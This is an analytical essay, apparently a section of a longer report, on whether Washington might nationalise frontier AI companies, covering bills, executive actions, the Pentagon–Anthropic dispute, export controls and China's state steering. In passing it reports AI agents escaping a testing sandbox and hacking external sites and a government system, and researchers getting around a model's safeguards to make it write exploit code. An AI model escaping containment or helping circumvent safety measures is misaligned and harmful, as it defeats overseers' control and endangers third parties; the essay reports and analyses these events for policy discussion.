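Karp's explanation fits much of what people in Washington say about AI. They worry about China, hackers, jobs and who will get the profits, and a smaller number also say that superintelligence could escape human control or kill everyone. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi reprints comments by the analyst Peter Wildeford, who sorted the worries he heard at a June 2025 House hearing into the race with China for economic and military advantage, mass unemployment, and the risk that any country building superintelligence would lose control of it. Only the last matches the prediction's premise that governments see superintelligence as an existential risk.

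Some members of Congress voiced that fear at the hearing. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She also asked whether the United States itself might lose control of such a system. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, suspected the testimony had scared many of his colleagues.

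Other legislators had more ordinary concerns. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes a private session that members of both parties held during the war with Iran. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about fake pornography. A Virginia Republican feared that a model might refuse, on moral grounds, to let the armed forces kill. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's electricity consumption and its use in the war. By November 2026 she wanted a ban on superintelligence to be among the new Congress's first acts, so legislators' priorities can change quickly.

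### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most explicit official call for a state project in November 2024. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. It wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so private firms would have done much of the work.

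The Commission's stated reason was competition with China. Its recommendation therefore suggests that officials might want a state project to win a race, but it is little evidence of what they would do if they feared extinction.

### A bill that mentions nationalisation

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill, S. 2938, that connects nationalisation to superintelligence much more directly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), as the bill is titled, would require the Department of Energy to test any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a system without taking part in the testing, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking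 the rules.

The department would use the tests to help Congress judge whether AI might escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. It would also draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". A detailed recommendation would be due within 360 days of the bill becoming law.

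This is close to the sequence Bostrom imagined, in which officials first see signs that superintelligence is near and then consider taking over. But the bill only asks that nationalisation be among the options, and Congress would still have to choose it. Its sponsors were also worried about other harms, and they want the department to study incidents including foreign adversaries turning AI into a weapon, threats to infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and jobs.

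The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. In May 2026 he was still telling reporters that Congress needed to legislate, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), the Republican-led Congress declined to restrict AI. S. 2938 has not become law. It will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

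### The warnings of 2026

Officials had more evidence to consider by the autumn of 2026. In July, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of OpenAI's supposedly secure testing environment. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores code, according to NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, adds that more than 1,000 agents took part and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their systems had hacked into other companies.

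Some of the incidents affected governments. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders said that Australia's prime minister had revealed an intrusion into the country's healthcare system by an OpenAI agent. He claimed this was the first known case of a rogue AI system breaching a sovereign government, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

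People who build the technology were giving starker warnings. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, responded that he put the chance of that at more than 10 per cent. Common Dreams quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, as saying that developers who fear extinction carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead. Amodei then called for slower development, and Altman and Musk backed him.

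None of these incidents involved a superintelligent system, and officials could easily disagree about what they meant. Someone worried about extinction could see agents ignoring their developers' restrictions as an early loss of control, while someone worried about hackers could see a dangerous product that needed better security.

### Trump's response

Donald Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September. In a series of posts, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it with the investigation into his campaign's ties to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. CBN's *Whole Thing Is a Hoax* reports that he was slightly more cautious when he phoned a technology summit the same day. He said that the country had to be "a little bit careful", but that this didn't mean stopping an industry, and that whoever won AI would win.

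Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful. He wanted the labs to accept responsibility and police themselves, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

The White House turned that approach into an accord on 29 September. Trump signed it with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they are voluntary, so for now each company still decides for itself whether to train a more dangerous model. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

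On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. The group's instructions are less concerned with superintelligence than its name suggests. Trump had begun calling all AI "super intelligence" and told the executive branch to use the term in official documents, so when he says he is completely in favour of super intelligence, he may mean little more than that he supports AI in general.

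The Force must report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. It won't do AI research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Under its charter, companies keep the main responsibility for managing risks, and the Force is to examine how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to hacks and other incidents. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists the vice-president, the defence secretary and Bessent among the members. The venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, takes part from outside the government.

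Clayton had rejected a pause a few days before his appointment. He told CNBC that the United States should not back away while other countries went ahead, and that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could already deal with harm from AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* also quotes him comparing AI to aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and its safety.

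In an interview on 17 October, Clayton wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". He said companies were responsible if their products hacked websites, and that the Force was considering compulsory reports of such incidents. Liability may well make companies more careful about visa forms, but it is a poor defence against extinction because nobody would survive to sue. Compulsory reports wouldn't give the government any power over development, but they could make a government takeover more likely by giving officials early evidence that developers were losing control.

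The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. It targets foreign states, international criminal groups and people or companies engaged in fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). One of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a state project is to protect American AI from foreign spies, so officials would have less reason to bring the laboratories into government if prosecutors and better security achieved that. But a task force that pursues human wrongdoers would do little against an AI system that acted on its own.

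### What the new Congress might do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Their plans are much more restrictive than Trump's. The most ambitious is a ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban.

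Their bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need approval to deploy such systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

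The new department could monitor frontier systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligent system. Companies that broke the law could be shut down, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders's office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, which suggests that they do not want a government project to build it either.

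Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Most other ideas before Congress are less drastic. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* and MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* describe several of those listed here.

| Proposal | Supporters | What the government could do |
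|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI | Sanders, Casar, Ansari | Stop the work |
| Binding safety standards, with outside audits before release | Senator Maria Cantwell | Hold companies to the standards |
| Agency modelled on the drug regulator | Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed | Supervise advanced systems and enforce rules |
| Federal charters like those for banks | Some Democrats | Set conditions for operating |
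| AI Kill Switch Act | Members of both parties | Make companies keep a way to turn systems off |
| Lawsuits against developers (the CLAIM Act draft) | Representative Lori Trahan | Let courts hold developers liable for harm |

None of these would put officials in charge of building frontier AI. A charter might come closest if the government attached enough conditions, but federally chartered banks still decide which loans to make.

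Few of the proposals are likely to become law soon. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who remains president until January 2029, can veto anything that passes. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licences, liability and taxes. They can hold hearings and demand documents more easily than they can pass laws. House committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

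Legislators still divide their attention between China and loss of control. In early December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, which they feared might have helped Beijing get more powerful chips. The Associated Press reports that the hearings added to the sense of urgency about AI. A resulting law might tighten controls on chip exports without addressing superintelligence.

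### Who wants public ownership

Sanders is the most useful test of the prediction because he supports both public ownership and a ban. He wants public shareholdings so that AI's wealth is shared, but he proposes to ban superintelligence, which he warns could end humanity. He evidently does not object in principle to taking shares from investors, so his choice of a ban suggests that he sees ownership as the wrong remedy for that danger.

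Schneier and his co-author, the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders, also want public ownership for reasons unrelated to extinction. Under their plan for taking over OpenAI and Anthropic after a financial failure, local or regional bodies would run the data centres like electricity or water utilities. Public managers could then make the models useful to everyone and stop companies duplicating one another's training runs. Schneier and his co-author call the goal of supplanting people with AGI fanciful, and they support nationalisation partly because they don't expect the technology to live up to its makers' promises.

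The journalist Spencer Ackerman is closer to the prediction. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the government to take the companies without paying their owners. His main concern is sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a few very rich men should rule, but he also worries about white-collar jobs. He is undecided about extinction, and thinks outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both.

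Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act, but it no longer lets the government requisition property. His plan would need a new law and probably a change in how courts interpret the Fifth Amendment's compensation requirement. The plan therefore suggests that fear of AI is entering left-wing arguments for nationalisation, but it is weaker evidence that a government could act on those arguments.

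Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both full nationalisation and government shareholdings. The institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out his view that competition reveals which products and methods work, and that state ownership would replace it with political decisions. He also fears for free speech, and would rather address concerns about AI through broad taxes or general regulation. These are strong objections if the state wants to share out profits or direct innovation, but an official who expected extinction would find them less persuasive, because slowing innovation would be one of the aims.

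According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks attributes AI alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated campaign linked to the elections. If officials accept that explanation, new warnings may make them more suspicious rather than more afraid.

The Trump administration has discussed government shareholdings in AI companies, even though Trump calls the extinction risk a hoax.

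### Disbelief or a different choice

The simplest explanation for why the government hasn't taken over frontier AI is that the officials who could order it don't believe superintelligence threatens humanity. Trump and Bessent have said as much. Their actions are also consistent with that view, since a government that expected extinction would be reckless to rely mainly on companies to prevent it when the companies' own leaders fear losing control.

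Public denials are imperfect evidence of what officials privately believe. A frightened president might stay calm in public to protect the stock market or avoid alarming Beijing. Trump's denials do not seem like an easy way to win votes, because he made them seven weeks before the midterm elections, during a growing backlash against AI. But Basu points to other reasons for them, including a booming stock market, technology executives competing for his attention and a chance to claim the AI boom as his own achievement.

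Some officials may also recognise a danger and think racing is the best answer. Clayton says being first would help the United States deal with risks, including ones nobody has yet identified, but he expects those risks to come particularly from foreign adversaries. His view is mainly about gaining an advantage over rivals, and Trump expressed a similar one when he said that whoever wins AI wins.

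This counts somewhat against the version of the prediction that relies on military advantage. The administration talks as if AI will decide which country leads the world, yet it has left development to competing private firms. Aschenbrenner could reply that officials still think of AI as an industry to lead rather than a weapon that could overthrow governments. Officials also believe the United States is well ahead. If they learned that China had nearly caught up, they might lose confidence in private companies, much as American officials moved faster on the atomic bomb when they thought Germany might be ahead.

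Legislators provide better evidence of what people who do take extinction seriously want. The legislators with the most developed plans mostly want to prohibit superintelligence or make companies prove their systems are safe. Hawley and Blumenthal are the exception, since they want nationalisation to be considered as an option.

In his December speech, Sanders said the experts' fears might be misplaced, but that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). A ban makes sense on that reasoning because it would cost the government much less than buying the companies. Politicians may therefore support a ban while they are only moderately worried, and never consider a takeover.

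But it is easier for a senator to propose a ban than for a president to impose one. If an intelligence agency reported that China was ignoring an agreement and was months from superintelligence, the president, not Sanders, would have to decide what to do. A president who shared Sanders's fears might choose a state project that Sanders would oppose.

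## The powers Washington has used over AI companies

Since 2023 the Biden and Trump administrations have made frontier AI developers report on their work, barred one from military contracts, cut foreigners off from two models and talked about taking shares in the companies. Most of these actions had little to do with extinction, but they are better evidence than speeches of how far officials will go.

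### A duty to report

In an executive order of 30 October 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a sufficiently powerful model. Until officials settled on a better threshold, this meant one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training runs, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share their safety test results.

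Biden's order left the companies private, and they could still release a model that had done badly in its tests as long as they told the government. Though mild, the order came closer than anything Washington did later to the prediction's premise that a government sees superintelligence as an existential risk. It defined the models it covered by the dangers they might pose, including help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Officials had that last danger in mind, at least as a possibility, and responded by asking companies for information.

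In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting requirement had lasted less than 15 months. Three days later, the White House said Biden's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and would stifle innovation.

In its last days, the Biden administration had also issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes.

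### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's. He told the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories into one platform. The department was to use it to train scientific foundation models (large models specialised in fields such as materials or fusion) and to build AI agents that test hypotheses.

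He did not tell the department to build a general-purpose model to rival those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The following month, all three companies and 21 other organisations signed agreements to collaborate on the mission.

The government owns most of the department's national laboratories and hires contractors to run them, so Genesis is government-owned, contractor-operated AI research, though not on frontier AI. Its hardware could matter more if a president changed his mind. One machine planned for the Argonne laboratory, near Chicago, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which at ordinary efficiency could pass Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations within a few weeks. The government would still lack the staff to train a frontier model.

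### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

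That month the Pentagon also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which might have let it demand Claude on its own terms. Instead, it stopped buying Claude. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and forbade contractors to use them in their work for it.

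The two threats are hard to reconcile, because forcing Anthropic to supply Claude makes sense if the armed forces can't do without it, while banning Claude makes sense if they can't trust it. One explanation is that officials mainly wanted Anthropic to give in and would use whichever power seemed likely to achieve that.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the statute before her, which concerned sabotage or subversion by an adversary, did not cover a company enforcing its usage limits in good faith. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that she also found the designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements on AI policy. Lin wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic"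 and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The other statute is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to disrupt how it works. Anthropic argued that words like "sabotage" showed that Congress had hostile acts in mind. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority held that a supplier can manipulate a product without bad intent, and that training restrictions into Claude was enough.

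The majority pointed out that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority concluded that the department could therefore reasonably worry that a vital defence system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation, which is nearly the opposite of what Lin had found.

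The facts were less favourable to the Pentagon than the result suggests. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude once it was in use, and that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law to stop foreign saboteurs. She warned that any contractor could now have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and being labelled a national security threat.

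In October the California injunction still stood and the other designation remained in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic then asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government had opposed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

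The Pentagon's stated motive was military supply. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, celebrated the September ruling by saying that no private company would insert its opinions into the chain of command. That resembles Aschenbrenner's objection to chief executives commanding powerful weapons. But Aschenbrenner wanted the state to take charge of the technology, while the Pentagon gave up access to one of the best models rather than accept the developer's conditions.

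Anthropic's owners kept the company, and its managers kept their two limits and still decided what to build. The contract was worth about 0.05% of the company's $380 billion valuation, so Anthropic could bear to lose it, though the ban on contractors could cost far more. A smaller firm that depended on military work would find it harder to refuse. For that firm, Henderson's warning describes real state control through purchasing.

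The ruling creates a problem for a government that fears losing control of AI. Training restrictions into a model is one of the main ways developers try to keep it from doing harm, and the court has now accepted that such training can make a supplier a security risk. The case concerned particular limits on military use, and a frightened government could write different contracts. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials who want a model to obey them may have little patience with safeguards that sometimes make it refuse.

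### Eighteen days of export controls

The Commerce Department went further in June 2026. On the 9th, Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners defending against cyberattacks. Officials had tested Fable 5 in advance, and a person close to Anthropic claimed they had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

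Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone.

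Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown examine in detail. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation under which the department can tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

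Neither ground fits easily. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology behind it. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. An essay in the Harvard Law Review says that a secret letter, issued without warning, withdrew a technology worldwide.

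The danger was hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

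If Anthropic is right, the government disabled a leading model over a capability that older models already had. Officials acted within days on disputed evidence, probably because hacking was a familiar danger and sending a letter was easy. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or was required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

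Customers had lost a product they were using, and one with employees in Canada sued. On 18 June, House members wrote to Lutnick that he appeared to be applying export controls in a significant new way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

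Anthropic made concessions first. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said this blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, significant computing power for government testing and research, and quick warnings about new ways around its safeguards. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick mentions a commitment to work with the government on releases but doesn't explain what that involves.

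For 18 days, the order gave the state a veto over who could use two frontier models, without changing ownership. It might have had wider effects if it had lasted. Anthropic needed a licence to let foreign nationals on its staff work with its best models, though export rules ordinarily exempt permanent residents. A government could slow a laboratory's research considerably by controlling which employees may work with its models.

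### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch its own new models while Fable 5 was unavailable. Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release them first to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios relies on a single unnamed source, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* confirms that the company limited the preview at the government's request.

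This was a request with no legal order behind it. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order asking agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which companies could give officials access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before its wider release (Fortune, 2026). Officials were still working out the details. The source told Axios that officials were worried about GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" abilities and wanted to be sure of its safeguards. So the request, too, was a response to cyber risk.

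The limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had shared their names with the government, but *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government had approved the companies. If OpenAI needed that approval, it had given up part of the decision to release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites a report that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical tests and talks with executives. OpenAI scheduled that launch for 9 July.

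OpenAI complained that this sort of process kept good tools from the people who needed them and should not become the long-term default. But it cooperated, and the delay was about as long as Sam Altman had told his staff to expect. Because the White House cleared the launch, OpenAI never had to decide whether to defy a government that had just forced a competitor's models offline. The episode therefore doesn't show whether officials could have blocked the launch without OpenAI's cooperation.

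### Shares in the companies

The federal government has gone further towards ownership in chipmaking than in AI development. In August 2025 it took a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company in grants and contracts. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* gives the figure as $11.1 billion, which includes $2.2 billion in grants paid earlier. The government got no board seats and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

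The government had obtained more control two months earlier, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. It received a golden share that lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in OpenAI that let the president veto large training runs would give the government serious control, even if it paid no dividend.

The talks about giving the public a stake in AI companies have been about money. Altman first suggested a public stake to Trump in 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Trump told reporters in June that "pieces" of AI companies might go to the public. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Bessent wanted to put any shares into the children's investment accounts named after Trump, while Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign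 wealth fund. Neither idea would have given officials a say over training or safety.

Most of the industry disliked the plan. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about it, and one lobbyist doubted that any company would seriously pursue it. The Financial Times then reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). A source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks.

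When Time later asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 1 October 2026). CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that he defended the Intel purchase as a deal made "for the country". None of these accounts describes a completed federal stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier developer.

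A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in September, nearly eight times what the government paid for its Intel shares. Critics worry about the government both regulating a company and profiting from it. If a pause in training halved OpenAI's value, the government would lose $35 billion on paper. That's a small sum compared with a real threat of extinction, but the prospect of losing it could make officials slower to act on a doubtful warning.

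In November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen "national champions" in AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*, the programme would help the companies expand abroad and compete with Chinese rivals, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If the report is accurate, the administration intends to promote Anthropic overseas while the Pentagon excludes it from military work. This looks more like several departments pursuing separate aims than a plan to bring the company under state control.

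### Whether control has built up

If soft nationalisation is under way, each measure should leave the state with somewhat more control than before.

| Measure | Stated motive | Who owned the developer | Who decided what it built and released | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, October 2023 | Safety, including loss of control | Private investors | The company, which had to inform officials | Revoked |
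| Export rule for model weights, January 2025 | National security | Private investors | The company, with licences for some exports | Not enforced |
| Intel shareholding, August 2025 | Chip supply and a return for taxpayers | Partly the state, but Intel makes chips | The company | In place |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Scientific and economic leadership | The state owns most of the laboratories | The state, for its own scientific models | Not a frontier project |
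| Exclusion of Anthropic, March 2026 | Military supply | Private investors | The company, which lost military customers | One designation struck down, one in force |
| Early-access order, June 2026 | Mainly cyber risk | Private investors | The company, which could share models early | Voluntary |
| Licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Cyber risk and foreign military intelligence | Private investors | The state could refuse foreign users | Withdrawn after 18 days |
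| Limit on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Cyber risk | Private investors | The company, at the government's request | Ended in July |
| Talks on a stake in OpenAI, June and July 2026 | Sharing the gains | Private investors | The company | No deal announced |

Washington has imposed five compulsory measures on frontier developers, counting the two designations of Anthropic separately, and only one survives. The president revoked one, his administration declined to enforce another, a court struck down a third and the Commerce Department withdrew a fourth. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the broader statute remains, though the full appeals court may still reconsider it. No frontier developer has moved on the ownership scale.

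Informal control has held up better. In 2023 officials asked to see test results, and by the summer of 2026 they were influencing who could use a model on its first day. OpenAI accepted a limit on who could use its model at launch without a legal order, and Anthropic promised earlier access after the government had demonstrated its power. The companies that signed September's accord also agreed to outside audits. These commitments are voluntary, but a company that has just seen a rival lose its best product for more than two weeks may not feel free to refuse.

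The Cairo Review and Kalash are therefore right that the state has become more involved, and Kalash can fairly count the Intel stake and the export order as nationalisation on his broad definition. The increase has mostly been in officials' influence over releases. They have not directed a frontier company's research, and the June order lapsed too quickly to be evidence of a steady build-up. The longer history is also uneven, because the government gave up its right to training reports in 2025 and then had to recover some of the same information through voluntary deals.

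Lutnick withdrew the controls imposed by his letter so soon that the courts may never rule on whether the law allowed them, which would leave the next commerce secretary free to try again. The appeals court's broad reading of the supply-chain law could also stand after the dispute with Anthropic ends. A president who became convinced of the danger from superintelligence could use both powers at once without a new act of Congress.

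The government did not cite existential risk as a motive for any action in the table after 2023. The Trump administration used strong powers over concerns about hacking and military supply, while its leaders dismissed the risk of extinction. Officials who believed in that risk might keep an order in force when they would otherwise drop it after 18 days of complaints.

They would also need a different kind of order. A licence requirement like Lutnick's controls who may use a model, so Anthropic could have kept training a more capable one while Fable 5 was offline. Nothing Washington did to the companies in 2026 required a developer to stop a training run.

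## What China and other governments have done

An American president who wanted to take over an AI company would probably need Congress's support and would certainly face a challenge in court. China's legislature and courts constrain its leaders much less. Yet DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns the Doubao chatbot, are still private companies. This suggests that state control doesn't depend mainly on whether officials can impose it.

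The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". It argues that officials have little reason to seize companies they can already influence in many other ways.

### How Beijing steers private developers

The Chinese state can get a seat on a company's board with very few shares. In 2021 an investor backed by the internet regulator bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to appoint one of its three directors. Chinese law also requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the party's rules call for one in any workplace with at least three party members. Outsiders can rarely tell how far managers defer to these organisations.

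Public money gives officials further influence. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Two months later investors linked to the city of Hangzhou put money into Zhipu, another leading model developer. But a law passed the same year reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy, and according to the Cairo Review, Beijing needs their competition and engineers.

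Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering the public any chatbot that could influence opinion. These rules are largely about political content, and they exempt models that are not offered to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a far more dangerous system for its own use without registering it.

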